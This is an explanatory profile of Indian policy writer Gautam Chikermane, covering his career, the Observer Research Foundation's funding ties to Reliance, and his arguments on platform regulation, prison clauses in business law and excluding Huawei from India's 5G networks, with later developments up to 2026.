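# Gautam Chikermane on AI regulation and India's digital economic policy

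## Who is Gautam Chikermane, and where does he write from?

Gautam Chikermane is an Indian writer on economics and strategy and a vice president of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. Before that he spent more than twenty years in business journalism and then worked for Reliance Industries, one of India's largest companies. His ORF profile lists his research areas as grand strategy (how a state combines its economic, diplomatic and military means over the long run), economics and foreign policy. It does not list technology, and he has written little about AI itself.

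Readers who follow AI policy will most likely come across Chikermane through his employer, ORF. It organises the Raisina Dialogue, a yearly conference on world politics in New Delhi. New Kerala's *India hosts global leaders as Raisina Dialogue 2026 focuses on AI, security* (2026) lists India's digital public systems and the security of chip supply among that year's main themes. ORF also takes grants for work on AI. MacArthur Foundation's grants page, *Observer Research Foundation*, records $50,000 in 2026 for a policy brief on AI for inclusion. ORF's authors sign their own views, though, so a colleague's paper on AI doesn't show what Chikermane thinks. His own writing concerns two subjects close to AI, the power of social media companies and the risk of Chinese telecoms equipment.

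### Career and books

The trade-press report *Gautam Chikermane joins Reliance Industries as New Media Director* (exchange4media, 2014) gives the fullest account of his career. He started as a trainee reporter at the magazine Business Today in 1992 and rose to special correspondent. In March 1998 he became executive editor of Outlook Money, a personal finance magazine, where he stayed for six years. He moved to The Financial Express, a business daily, as executive editor in 2004. After ten months he left for The Indian Express, where he was editor for special projects for three years. His last newspaper post was executive editor for business at Hindustan Times.

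He joined Reliance in April 2014 as new media director, in charge of its entire digital media wing. He told exchange4media that he was joining to roll out what he believed would be "India's largest media platform". He has therefore seen the digital economy both from a newsroom and from inside a company that was investing heavily in it. His published biographies do not describe what he built at Reliance or give the dates he left and started at ORF. ORF published a book of his in 2018, and by December 2019 he was signing its papers as vice president.

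Most of his books are about economic policy and the politics around it. *Five Decades of Decay* came out in 1997, and *70 Policies that Shaped India* (2018) covers independence in 1947 to 2017. *Reform Nation* (2022) covers the years from P.V. Narasimha Rao, the prime minister who opened up the economy in 1991, to Narendra Modi. *Jailed for Doing Business*, which he co-wrote the same year, is about the prison terms in India's business laws. *The Disrupter* (2014) is about the politician Arvind Kejriwal and the rise of the Aam Aadmi Party. He also edited *India 2030* (2021), a collection about the decade ahead.

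A smaller group of his works deals with Indian philosophy and epic. The Bangalore Literature Festival's speaker biography, *Gautam Chikermane*, lists eight books to 2022. They include *Tunnel of Varanavat* (2016), whose title comes from the Sanskrit epic the Mahabharata, and *Reading Sri Aurobindo* (2022), a volume he co-edited on the philosopher and nationalist. He has since brought this interest into his work on foreign policy. *India's Grand Strategy* (2024) builds, according to its subtitle, on "Bharat's Ancient Statecraft" (Bharat is the Indian name for the country).

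The way he describes his field has also changed. In 2019, his ORF biography listed only economic policy. By 2026, Delphi Economic Forum's *Gautam Chikermane*, written for a conference in Greece, listed grand strategy first, followed by international relations, economics and the Mahabharata.

None of these books is about technology, and none of the ten essays on his author page at the magazine Open, which run from October 2017 to February 2025, has a title that suggests the subject (Open's *Gautam Chikermane* includes "The Dance of Shiva" and "The War of Dharma"). His views on technology appear in shorter pieces, chiefly *5G Infrastructure, Huawei's Techno-Economic Advantages and India's National Security Concerns* (2019), which argues against letting Huawei into India's networks, and an essay on Twitter that the Observer Research Foundation published in 2021. He approaches both topics as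 an economic writer with a growing interest in state power. Neither piece requires much knowledge of how the technology works, and readers are unlikely to find in his work the detail on models, testing or computing power that specialists in AI policy supply.

### ORF, its funders and the government

ORF was founded on 5 September 1990. Eurasia Review's author page, *Observer Research Foundation*, describes it as a private non-profit think tank set up to influence public policy, whose first project was to bring economists and policymakers together behind an agenda for economic reform. India began to dismantle its system of industrial licences in 1991. ORF's origin makes it a good fit for Chikermane, whose main subject is reform. ORF lists its president, Samir Saran, among its trustees.

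Reliance was close to ORF from the start. The Caravan's *Readiness and Reliance* (2019), a magazine investigation of ORF's aims, begins with Reliance's founder, Dhirubhai Ambani, wanting to own a newspaper after The Indian Express published damaging articles about the company. In late 1988 Ambani's son-in-law bought a struggling Bombay weekly, which became the Observer of Business and Politics. Its first editor left within months, and Ambani replaced him with R.K. Mishra, whom he trusted.

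ORF publishes the contributions it receives. Observer Research Foundation's *Domestic contributions received* lists them by quarter from April 2016 to March 2025. Reliance Industries appears in 35 of the 36 quarters, all but the last quarter of 2023. Its contributions total about 1.6 billion rupees, including one payment from a sister company, Reliance Ventures. In the final year, Reliance gave 225 million rupees (roughly 2.7 million US dollars) of the 370 million that ORF received from domestic donors. Observer Research Foundation's *Foreign contributions received* lists about 185 million rupees for the same twelve months, so Reliance supplied about 41 per cent of all the money ORF declared that year.

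Reliance also gives a different type of money from nearly all the other domestic donors, whose "project funding" pays for a particular study or event. Its contributions are "core funding", which an institution can spend on anything, including salaries and rent. In the year to March 2025 Reliance was the only domestic donor of core funding. Over the nine years, only two companies outside the Reliance group gave any: a housing lender in 2016 and 2017, and Coca-Cola in 2022. Core funding may leave researchers freer than a commission would, because it isn't tied to a specific paper. But it may also make the institution more dependent on the donor, because an institution can drop a project and carry on, while losing its main source of core funding would threaten everything it does.

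Reliance's share may have fallen since. Foreign contributions rose to about 295 million rupees in the year to March 2026, and nearly two thirds of that came from the Gates Foundation. The published domestic figures stop a year earlier, so the current split is uncertain. The relationship continues. In May 2026 Reliance Foundation (2026), the group's charitable arm, released a joint study with ORF of ten years of the foundation's own development work in 3,000 villages.

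This matters because Reliance has a large commercial stake in technology policy. The Economist's *Can Mukesh Ambani pull off his biggest gamble yet?* (2026) reported in May that the group was preparing to float Jio Platforms, its telecoms arm, at an expected value of $130bn to $150bn, and that its chairman wanted to turn the conglomerate into a technology giant. Reliance also agreed in October 2024 to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which train and run AI models, for a planned data centre in Jamnagar in western India, according to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Reliance Industries*. Rules on telecoms equipment, online platforms or AI would affect the company.

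Chikermane is thus a former Reliance executive at a think tank whose largest domestic donor is Reliance, and he writes on matters in which Reliance has an interest. Readers should know about these ties, but they are not evidence that the company has influenced any particular argument of his, and neither the contribution lists nor the accounts of his career contain such evidence. Huawei gave ORF a million rupees in late 2016, and three years later ORF published his case for keeping Huawei out. This suggests that donations don't always decide the conclusion, though a single small grant three years old is a weak test of independence. American technology companies also appear repeatedly in the lists. Facebook, Microsoft and Google together gave about 17 million rupees in the year to March 2025, around 3 per cent of the total.

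ORF is tied to the Indian government more by joint work than by money. India's foreign ministry gave it about 15.5 million rupees in the year to March 2025, all of it for projects. That was down from 52 million the year before and is a small fraction of what Reliance gives. But the ministry is also ORF's partner in the Raisina Dialogue, and few think tanks hold such a large diplomatic event with their own government. The 2026 event brought together more than 3,000 people from 120 countries, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

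In March 2024, Dawn's *India plans its own democracy index, after global rankings downgrade* relayed an Al Jazeera report that the Modi government had approached ORF for a home-grown democracy index to counter India's falling marks from international groups. The Wire's *Govt hires ORF to make new democracy ratings index after downgrading* carried the same report, with an unnamed official's account of a review meeting at NITI Aayog, the government's own policy institute. The story rests on anonymous sources, but if it is right, the government considered ORF suitable to produce a rating in which the government had a strong interest. The MacArthur Foundation calls ORF independent and non-partisan, and it is legally a private body, but it works closely enough with ministries that its authors write for readers in government as much as for the public. This matters when one of them advises the state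 to use its powers or give some up.

### Platforms, public infrastructure and two ways to regulate

Indian law calls a service that carries other people's content, such as a social network, internet provider or online marketplace, an *intermediary*. The Information Technology Act of 2000 gives intermediaries a *safe harbour*, which protects them from liability for what their users post if they meet certain conditions. If someone uploads a defamatory video, that person can face a claim, but the platform is protected as long as it has met its own duties, which include acting on valid orders to remove material. A platform that fails in those duties can lose the protection and face a claim over the video too. In 2021 the government issued new rules under the Act to spell out the "due diligence" it expects of intermediaries and to reassert its power over them (Chanakya Forum, 2024). Whoever sets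 the conditions for safe harbour can therefore change how platforms behave without writing a new law on speech. Safe harbour is harder to apply when an AI system composes the text itself, because it is then unclear whose content the service is carrying.

*Digital public infrastructure*, or DPI, means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data on which public and private services are built. India's two best-known examples are Aadhaar and UPI. Aadhaar is a twelve-digit identity number tied to a person's fingerprints and iris scans. A bank or welfare office can confirm a person's identity by checking a fingerprint against the central database, so it does not need its own identity system. UPI, the Unified Payments Interface, moves money instantly between accounts at different banks. A customer can use one company's app to pay a shopkeeper who uses another's, because both apps connect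 to the same system. As with a public road, everyone shares the infrastructure and companies compete in what they run on it, so no single firm owns the identity or payment network on which the others depend. DPI also gives the state, or bodies close to it, a central place in the digital economy, so it comes up in arguments about privacy and state power as well as growth.

Governments can regulate how companies use technology through detailed requirements or broad duties. *Rules-based regulation* sets specific requirements that a company either meets or breaks. For example, India's 2021 rules for large platforms, as Chakravorti describes them in *The folly of an 'atmanirbhar' internet*, gave each platform three months to appoint a chief compliance officer, a contact person and a resident grievance officer, and to have an office with an Indian address. An inspector could easily check all of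 these. *Principles-based regulation* sets a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care to protect users from harm, and a regulator or judge decides how it applies in each case. Rules help companies plan and give officials less room for favouritism, but they go out of date, and a company can comply fully while doing harm that nobody foresaw. Principles last longer and cover new conduct, but they create uncertainty and give more discretion to whoever applies them. How much that matters depends on how far one trusts the regulator and the courts. Laws usually mix the two approaches, and Indian platform law does so openly. It requires "due diligence", which is a principle, and the 2021 rules turned much of that principle into specific requirements.

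## How does he think governments should regulate business and online platforms?

Chikermane wants the Indian state to threaten ordinary businesses less and to exert more control over large online platforms. He makes the first argument in a long study built on a count of penalties in business law, and the second in a short, angry essay dated the day after the government served a notice on Twitter. He published the two within nine months of each other.

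### Prison terms in business law

In *Jailed for Doing Business*, Chikermane and Agrawal (2022) tried to count every provision in Indian business law that can lead to a prison sentence. They counted in "compliances", each a single thing that a law or rule requires a business to do, such as file a return, keep a register or put up a notice. The data came from TeamLease RegTech, a regulatory technology firm that spent seven years gathering rules from ministries, regulators and local authorities. A team of fifty lawyers picked out those that carried a prison term.

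| | Central | State | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business laws | 678 | 858 | 1,536 |
| Duties on businesses | 25,537 | 43,696 | 69,233 |
| Laws with prison clauses | 244 | 599 | 843 |
| Prison clauses | 5,239 | 20,895 | 26,134 |

Nearly 38 per cent of all the duties carry a possible prison sentence. Most of the terms are under three years, though 207 clauses allow more than ten. The Factories Act of 1948, together with 58 sets of rules, accounts for 8,682 of these clauses, a third of the total. The Act sets a maximum of two years for breaking any of its provisions, so a manager who fails to whitewash a latrine on time faces the same possible sentence as one who ignores a basic safeguard.

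Chikermane and Agrawal reach the total of 26,134 by adding up state rules across the country, so a duty that appears in twenty states counts twenty times, and no company faces all of them. Even so, a car-parts maker with a single plant in one of their case studies had 669 duties, 461 of them with prison terms. A maker with ten plants in ten states had 4,085 with prison terms. Their figures count penalties written into law and do not include prosecutions or convictions. They argue that the threat of prison alone lets inspectors extract bribes, but they rely on what they call anecdotal evidence for this.

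Some of their comparisons with ordinary crime are also overstated. They put sedition in the same sentencing band, one to three years, as failing to publish a grievance officer's contact details on a website, but the penal code allowed life imprisonment for sedition. Agrawal has a commercial interest too, since he co-founded and runs TeamLease RegTech, as the Indian news site BOOM reported. His firm gains from attention to the complexity of Indian law, although the simplification he recommends would presumably reduce its business.

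The reforms Chikermane and Agrawal propose stop well short of deregulation. They would keep prison for wilful harm, such as damaging workers' health or evading tax, but replace it with a fine for late or faulty paperwork, usually three to five times the cost of the lapse. Before writing a new rule, officials would have to define the problem, show with data that the market had failed, and explain why punishment was the cheapest fix. Every prison clause would be reviewed at least once every five years under a "sunset clause", which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Chikermane and Agrawal also want each government to make the changes through a single law, because they expect ministries to defend their own powers if reform goes department by department.

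Parliament has since moved in this direction. The Jan Vishwas ("public trust") Act of 2023 decriminalised 183 provisions in 42 Acts, according to Sourav's *Trust Over Fear*. A second Act, passed in 2026, covers 784 provisions in 79 central Acts and decriminalises 717 of them, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. PRS Legislative Research's *The Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Bill, 2026* puts the number of Acts at 80. The president signed it on 7 April, but Lexplosion's *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026 receives assent* explains that it takes effect only on dates the government announces. Amending dozens of laws at once comes close to the single statute that Chikermane and Agrawal wanted. But the two Acts change only central law, and Chikermane and Agrawal found four fifths of the prison clauses in state law. The new labour codes, which took effect in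 November 2025 and replace the Factories Act among others, may matter more. Chikermane and Agrawal expected them to halve the prison provisions in the central labour laws.

It is hard to tell how much the monograph contributed to any of this. Debroy and Sinha's *Unnecessary and redundant penalties should be taken out of the law books* cited it approvingly, and Bibek Debroy then chaired the prime minister's economic advisory council, so the monograph had readers close to the government. But the government had begun easing criminal penalties in company law by 2020, before the monograph appeared.

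### Twitter's label and the five questions

On 18 May 2021 Sambit Patra, a spokesman for India's governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), made two posts about a document that he attributed to the opposition Congress party and that Congress called a forgery. That month Twitter labelled both posts "Manipulated media". It also labelled posts by several other BJP figures. The government asked Twitter to remove the label because police were still investigating. In an informal note, the government added that moderating content put Twitter's status as an intermediary, and therefore its safe harbour, in doubt.

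Chikermane took the government's side in the Observer Research Foundation's *The ‘government’ of Twitter has to follow the government of India, period* (2021). He concedes that Twitter's label might be correct and that, as a matter of self-regulation, the company is "perfectly within its rights" to apply its own policy, but he objects that it reached a verdict before the police did. He then raises five questions about platforms in general.

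He thinks the rules for Twitter, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube should depend on whether they are media companies or technology platforms. If they make editorial choices, such as labelling a post or banning a user, he counts them as media and therefore subject to libel laws, which he considers weak. If they are platforms, he thinks they must carry all opinions, including those they disagree with, except hate speech and violent speech as defined by Indian law.

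Chikermane thinks any manipulation by a platform would amount to interference in India's democracy, because the country is always holding an election somewhere. He compares this with what the United States accuses Russia of doing. Yet he adds that companies that choose to be media may push their politics freely. These positions are hard to reconcile, because the same slanted labelling would be foreign interference or press freedom depending on whether the company had chosen to be a platform or a media company.

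He thinks regulation, including the decision whether to regulate at all, should start from the interests of citizens. He warns people who enjoy seeing their opponents labelled that the practice will eventually harm them too.

If the state does step in, it must choose between detailed rules and broad principles. Chikermane thinks detailed rules would be "impossible" at the scale of these platforms and would need constant rewriting. Companies would also use the exact wording as a defence. Principles would make business easier, but the outcome of any dispute would depend on "the preferences of a judge". He leans towards principles but does not fully commit to them.

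Chikermane asks whether platforms supply a private good or a public one. They are listed companies, but they showed a power that he thinks goes beyond economics when they removed Donald Trump, then the American president. He rejects nationalisation for India as "fraught with failure". As a middle course, he proposes that each company have a compliance officer who reports to neither its chief executive nor its board. The officer would answer to a "government-enabled oversight mechanism" of experts in technology, governance, consumer rights and corporate law. He also suggests a new legal category for platforms, part public and part private.

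India's 2021 platform rules already required a chief compliance officer, but that officer is a senior employee of the company. Chikermane's officer would work inside the company but answer to someone else, which is a much bigger intrusion. He doesn't say whether the officer could veto a label or only report it, who would pay the officer's salary, or whether the company could appeal, and these details would determine how big the intrusion is.

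### Does moderation make a platform a publisher?

Under American law, platforms can edit what users post and keep their immunity. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, and a separate clause protects it when it removes material in good faith. A platform is liable for its own words, including the text of a label, but adding a label does not make it liable for the post underneath. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court also reasoned that a platform's choices in compiling a feed of users' posts are protected speech. A country could make platforms choose between editing and immunity, as Chikermane would like, but that would be a change in the law.

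Indian law offers more support for his side. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives intermediaries safe harbour on several conditions, including that they do not "select or modify" the information they transmit. Read strictly, this condition could rule out much moderation. But the government's own 2021 rules say that a platform does not break it by voluntarily removing prohibited content. The rules also expect large platforms to look for some kinds of illegal material themselves, and it would be odd to demand moderation and then withdraw protection from companies that moderate. Labels are a harder case because the provision on removal does not mention them. The government's note to Twitter was therefore arguable on labels but weak on moderation in general.

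Chikermane also misdescribes an American precedent he relies on. He calls Trump's Executive Order 13925, signed in May 2020, a "law" and writes that it "pulled the plug" on platforms' protections. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot amend a statute. This one directed the Commerce Department to ask the communications regulator to reinterpret Section 230, agencies to review their spending on platform advertising, and the attorney general to draft legislation. The regulator adopted no new rule before Joe Biden revoked the order in May 2021, so the platforms' immunity never changed.

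The mistake affects his argument because he treats the revocation as proof that "today's laws can be changed tomorrow". Biden could undo the order with a signature only because Congress had never passed it, and a statute would have been harder to reverse. The episode suggests, if anything, that India should put platform rules into legislation rather than executive instructions.

He conflates law and government elsewhere too. In his title he demands that Twitter follow the government, while in parts of the essay he calls for it to follow "the sovereign law". A ministry's request that a company take down its own label is not a statute or a court order. In support, he quotes a German statement about Trump's removal, but it would allow limits on speech only by law and within a framework set by the legislature, which is a stricter test than the one in his title.

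### Can a government-enabled overseer be neutral?

The labels that prompted the essay were on the governing party's posts, and the government wanted the labels removed. An oversight body chosen by ministers would have had to rule on a complaint from the government that had chosen it.

Chikermane's nearest answer is his reminder that "the government of the day may not be in power tomorrow". He points out that laws can change as well, so he is not claiming that good rules would outlast governments. He is telling partisans that they should want arrangements they could live with under their opponents. This is a sound reason to design a neutral body, but whether the body is actually neutral depends on who appoints the experts, whether ministers can dismiss them, and whether they must publish their reasons. And the prospect of losing office restrains a government only if it expects to lose, while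 the BJP has led India's government since 2014.

India has since created appeal committees that resemble his expert body, though they have no officer inside the companies. Under an October 2022 amendment to the platform rules, the central government appoints these committees to hear users' complaints about platforms' moderation decisions. In 2023 the government went further and gave itself the power to set up a fact-checking unit that would identify false statements about its own business. The Bombay High Court struck that provision down in September 2024. Given the fact-checking plan, the worry about governments judging their own cases seems to be a practical one in India.

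### Do the two works agree?

Chikermane is more consistent on method than on the size of the state. In both works, he distrusts long lists of detailed requirements and wants broad principles to come first. To resolve the dilemma in his fourth question, the monograph proposes that legislatures adopt principles-based standards for drafting, then write specific rules that meet them. It also counts breaching the Information Technology Act's rule on the grievance officer's contact details among the trivial offences that can lead to prison, an argument a platform's local staff could use in their own defence.

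The monograph and the earlier essay differ on official discretion. In the monograph, Chikermane and Agrawal complain that unelected officials write regulations with little accountability, and that inspectors use their powers for private gain. Nine months earlier, in the essay, Chikermane had proposed giving a government-backed body its own officer inside private companies. He did not test that proposal against the criteria that the monograph would apply to any new rule. The essay relies on the Patra case, Trump's removal and the American order. It gives no data on biased labelling and does not compare the proposal with cheaper remedies such as a right of appeal.

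These positions may be consistent if he fears whichever side has too much power. A small factory owner is weak against an inspector, while Facebook can defy a president. He may also trust the Indian state more in disputes with foreign companies than with Indian ones, since he describes the platforms as "transnational" and their conduct as interference. He states neither explanation, so both are inferences. The first is easier to defend, and it would justify stricter duties for all very large companies, including Indian ones.

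### Takedown orders and AI labels since 2021

Twitter, now called X, later fought the Indian government over a different power. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the government block content on listed grounds and under a set procedure. Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform can lose its safe harbour if it ignores an official notice about unlawful content. The government sends these notices through a portal called Sahyog. X argued that officials were using Section 79(3)(b) to issue what amounted to blocking orders without the safeguards of Section 69A.

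The Karnataka High Court dismissed X's petition in September 2025, in language Chikermane might have used. Justice M. Nagaprasanna said that social media could not be left in "anarchic freedom", according to Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground*. He also refused to apply American free-speech doctrine, as Bose (2025) reported in *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil*. He held that X, as a foreign company, could not claim the right to free speech, which the constitution reserves for citizens. A critic in The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* accused the court of "paying lip service" to the constitutional limits on restricting speech.

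X appealed and told the court that it had received 29,118 requests in the first half of 2025, according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition*. The appeal has not been decided. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reported that on 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed the appeal and three related cases while considering the government's request that it hear all four. Kunal Kamra, a comedian, and Haresh Jagtiani, a senior lawyer, brought two of the other cases. They can invoke the free-speech right that X could not, so their petitions may test the system more directly.

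The portal is still running. In August X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction to join it, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). In October the Supreme Court, hearing a matter about child abuse material, said it hoped the portal would eventually do much more than it can now, as Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) reported. That comment was favourable to one use of the portal, but it does not settle whether the portal is lawful. Its use on political speech is more contested. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reported that officials were using Section 79(3)(b) to have posts by journalists, activists and political parties taken down, with little transparency or legal recourse. Chikermane's idea of putting officials' demands before a panel of outside experts would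 at least be an improvement on this, if the panel were independent.

The government has also made labelling a legal duty for audio and visual material created or altered with AI so that it appears real, through amendments to the 2021 rules in force since 20 February 2026. The amendments exempt routine editing and changes that improve accessibility, according to Rediff's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, deepfakes* (2026). Synthetic material must also carry information about its origin, and platforms have wider duties to detect unlawful content themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Once an authority or court flags unlawful content, a platform has three hours to remove it. The limit is two hours in sexual and impersonation cases, according to Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability*,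 which also raises concerns about platforms having to disclose users' identities.

This duty is close to the practice Chikermane objected to, but Twitter's labels took more judgement. An AI label depends on how someone made a picture or recording, while Twitter also considered whether a user had shared the material deceptively and whether it was likely to cause serious harm. In 2021 Twitter applied its own policy, but platforms now apply a definition from Indian rules, which fits his demand that they follow Indian law.

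His objection about timing is harder to meet. He criticised Twitter for labelling Patra's posts while police were still investigating them. If a party spokesman posted an AI-altered video today, the platform would have to label it without waiting for an investigation, and could lose its safe harbour if it knowingly allowed the video without a label.

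## How does he want India to deal with foreign technology and foreign rules?

Chikermane wants India to keep companies from hostile states out of the systems it depends on, even when they sell good equipment at the lowest price. He argued this in December 2019, when India was deciding whether Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, could supply the country's 5G mobile networks. He objects mainly to China, and writes that Huawei would be welcome if it came from a friendly country.

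### The case against Huawei

5G networks connect cars, power grids and hospital equipment as well as phones. Chikermane therefore classes them as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose destruction would damage a country's security, economy or safety. He imagines a hostile supplier sending false signals to driverless cars, altering the images used in remote surgery or planting spyware in a stock exchange. Networks are also expensive to replace, so a bad choice of supplier is hard to undo.

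His legal argument rests on four articles of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and assist intelligence work. Article 9 provides rewards for those who make major contributions, Article 12 lets intelligence agencies retain organisations to carry out work for them, and Article 14 allows the agencies to "request" help. Chikermane reads Article 14 together with Article 7 and concludes that a Chinese company cannot refuse such a request. He also cites a Swedish law firm, Mannheimer Swartling, which thought the law could apply to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

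This is a reasonable reading, but he stretches it when he writes that Chinese law obliges Huawei to collect intelligence wherever it operates. The articles he quotes require companies to help the intelligence agencies, not to spy on their own initiative. Huawei said that it had never been asked to add a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) and that Chinese law did not compel it to. Chikermane has little evidence to the contrary. He relies on American intelligence allegations about Huawei's funding, an American indictment for stealing trade secrets, and a Bloomberg report, denied by Apple and Amazon, about sabotage chips in other companies' hardware. But his argument doesn't depend on a past offence, because if Huawei cannot refuse its government, the danger lies in what that government may want during the decades the network is in use.

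Chikermane thinks India's disputed 3,488-kilometre border with China, which he calls "the final hurdle" to Huawei's entry, gives China a motive to disrupt Indian infrastructure through the company's equipment. He accepts that equipment from Finland or South Korea could also be used for intrusion. He also accepts that Huawei poses a smaller risk to Germany and Italy, because China would gain nothing by disrupting their infrastructure. India, however, is a rival that fought a war with China in 1962, and China supports Pakistan against it. His argument therefore relies more on the border than on any technical finding about Huawei's equipment.

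Chikermane concedes that Huawei held the most 5G patents and that its equipment cost about 20 per cent less than Ericsson's or Nokia's. He overstates its reach when he writes that it runs the networks of 60 per cent of Europe, since the article he cites reported that Europe accounted for nearly 60 per cent of Huawei's 5G contracts.

He expects Huawei's competitors to catch up on technology and price. In the meantime, he thinks the extra cost would be small when spread over two decades, though he doesn't estimate the total, and that the government could offset it by charging operators less for radio spectrum. He also predicts that patriotism would lead customers to leave any operator that used Huawei. Yet Indians were already using 3G and 4G networks that Huawei had helped build over the previous decade, according to Nachiappan in *Technology and China-India Relations*.

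He recommends keeping every Chinese company out of all critical infrastructure, and calls a ban on Huawei "only the first step". The exclusion would last until China showed a "visible and verifiable change of intent". Until relations improved, he would offer China at most a delay in launching 5G, to give it time to reform its laws.

### Six policy contexts

Chikermane sets out six "policy contexts" for the government to debate as it drafts its 5G policy. Most concern how India would manage without Huawei.

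He begins with *indigenisation*, or developing Indian hardware and software. India's space and nuclear programmes persuade him that it can be done, and he points to a 5G test network led by the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. He wants an open system, "like Linux for telecommunications", so that India doesn't have to choose between American and Chinese technology. (Linux is an operating system whose code anyone can inspect and change.)

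He usually wants the state to interfere less in business, and under *government in business* he lists the failures of state-owned companies, including Air India and the telecoms operators BSNL and MTNL. But he makes a large exception for security. He would create several organisations modelled on the Indian space agency, or partnerships between the state and private companies, and would let a merged BSNL and MTNL try out 5G equipment. He accepts that the result might not be the most advanced or the cheapest.

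*Government as enabler* is closer to his usual economics. The state would set policy and provide money, while companies would get more freedom in how they run laboratories and factories and use labour. Universities could recruit from anywhere and at any salary, but would be accountable for their results.

Chikermane calls it *technological nationalism* when a government uses its power to build up the country's own technology companies. China has done this with state funding, government purchasing, its own technical standards, pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology, and industrial espionage. He thinks a democracy would struggle to copy the model but that India should study it before negotiating with China.

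He advises India not to rush. Indian cities were not ready for driverless cars, and a Supreme Court ruling on what operators owed the government had left two of the three largest telecom operators short of money. India could wait a few years, buy a more mature technology and suffer "no major loss".

He suggests that Huawei could force down other suppliers' prices, and calls it a "pricing watchdog" more efficient than any regulator. This is hard to reconcile with a ban, because Ericsson and Nokia have less reason to cut their prices for India if they know Huawei cannot win the contract. Huawei's prices in other countries might still give Indian buyers a benchmark.

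Indigenisation depends heavily on Chikermane's advice not to rush. In *5G, Huawei & Geopolitics*, a 2019 paper for the Takshashila Institution in Bangalore, Kewalramani and Kanisetti called it "simply unviable" to develop Indian equipment in time for the 5G launch. Chikermane can answer that the launch should wait. But they also cite a government study that put 5G's cumulative benefit to India at $1 trillion by 2035, and he doesn't estimate how much of that India would lose by waiting.

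### A ban or a restricted role?

The government's committee on 5G was split. In *5G*, Benegal wrote that India could ban Huawei, admit it freely, or restrict and test its equipment. Some operators wanted Huawei. Sunil Mittal, the chairman of Airtel, said in October 2019 that India must not ban the company and rated its technology above Ericsson's and Nokia's, according to Swarajya's *Modi Government’s Move To Cancel China’s Huawei From India’s 5G Trials*.

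Kewalramani and Kanisetti proposed the restricted role. They would have kept Chinese suppliers out of the core, the central systems that control a network and route its traffic, and allowed them into less sensitive parts. Operators would buy from several suppliers so that none became indispensable, and the government would publish a list of trusted ones. They also thought Huawei's presence could be useful in diplomacy, because India would have more leverage over China if Chinese companies had more at stake in India. And they warned that Donald Trump might drop the American campaign against Huawei in exchange for a deal with China, leaving the countries that had joined the campaign exposed.

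In *India should ignore US-China politics in making Huawei call*, Krishnan argued that India should base its decision on technical grounds and weigh what a complete ban would cost companies and consumers. Britain then believed it could manage the risk by confining Huawei to non-core equipment. Krishnan doubted that India had the institutions to do the same, and he rejected the idea that Huawei was no different from a Western company with government ties. He and Chikermane therefore disagreed more about how India should reach its decision than about Huawei.

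Chikermane doesn't consider excluding Huawei only from the network's core, which is a serious gap because that was the main alternative to his proposal. He could have argued that core and non-core equipment are harder to separate in 5G, as Australian officials did, or that India lacked the inspectors to enforce the separation. Either argument would have been stronger than his appeal to consumer nationalism.

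Excluding Chinese suppliers also leaves many weaknesses in place. An analysis published by the Centre for Internet & Society (2020) explained that early 5G would run on top of 4G networks and inherit their flaws, that connected devices would give attackers more ways in, and that the standards made some encryption optional. A foreign state can also attack a network without owning the company that supplied it. The analysis nevertheless favoured excluding Huawei, alongside a cybersecurity law that would give telecoms companies a duty of care. Chikermane admits that Chinese parts could arrive inside equipment from Ericsson or Samsung. He relies on the final manufacturer being accountable in a democracy, which gives India someone to hold responsible but does not help it find compromised components.

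The Centre for Internet & Society analysis also raised the possibility that a ban would leave Reliance, which said it had developed its own 5G technology, as India's main or only provider. Reliance, ORF's largest domestic donor, had built Jio's 4G network with Samsung. Airtel and Vodafone had applied to run 5G trials with Huawei, so a ban threatened them more than Jio. Chikermane doesn't discuss how the costs would differ between operators. The security argument holds no matter who profits, but this omission weakens his claim that a ban would cost little.

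### What India did

India at first went against his advice. The Week's *Much at stake* (2020) recounted that the telecoms minister allowed Huawei into the 5G trials on 30 December 2019, weeks after Chikermane's paper appeared. Fighting on the border in Ladakh changed the politics. In the Observer Research Foundation's *The Ladakh lesson* (2020), published that May, Chikermane urged the government to reverse the decision. He compared using Huawei or ZTE, another Chinese supplier, to asking the Chinese Communist Party to run India's elections.

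Twenty Indian soldiers died in a clash in the Galwan Valley in June 2020, and two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps. In May 2021 it approved 5G trials with equipment from Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and C-DOT, an Indian state developer, and left Huawei out. In *India Draws a Line in the 5G Sand*, Chikermane's ORF colleague Pant (2021) identified Galwan as the turning point but also credited India's growing technology partnerships with Western countries. The sequence suggests that the clash influenced the government more than any paper did, though the clash was the kind of danger Chikermane had warned about.

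The government did this without a formal ban on Huawei. The Institute of South Asian Studies (2023) described the company as "banned", while Pant noted in 2021 that India had not prohibited it outright. The descriptions differ because the government used a purchasing rule. In December 2020, the Cabinet Committee on Security cleared a directive that has, since June 2021, required operators to buy new network equipment from "trusted sources" approved by the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The directive names no country and does not require operators to remove equipment they already use.

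India reached roughly the result Chikermane wanted for new 5G networks, but by a method closer to Kewalramani and Kanisetti's proposal, which combined a list of trusted suppliers with a final decision by that cabinet committee. An approval system is easier to adjust than a ban because officials can admit or refuse a supplier without changing the law. It also gives officials the kind of discretion that Chikermane distrusts in business regulation.

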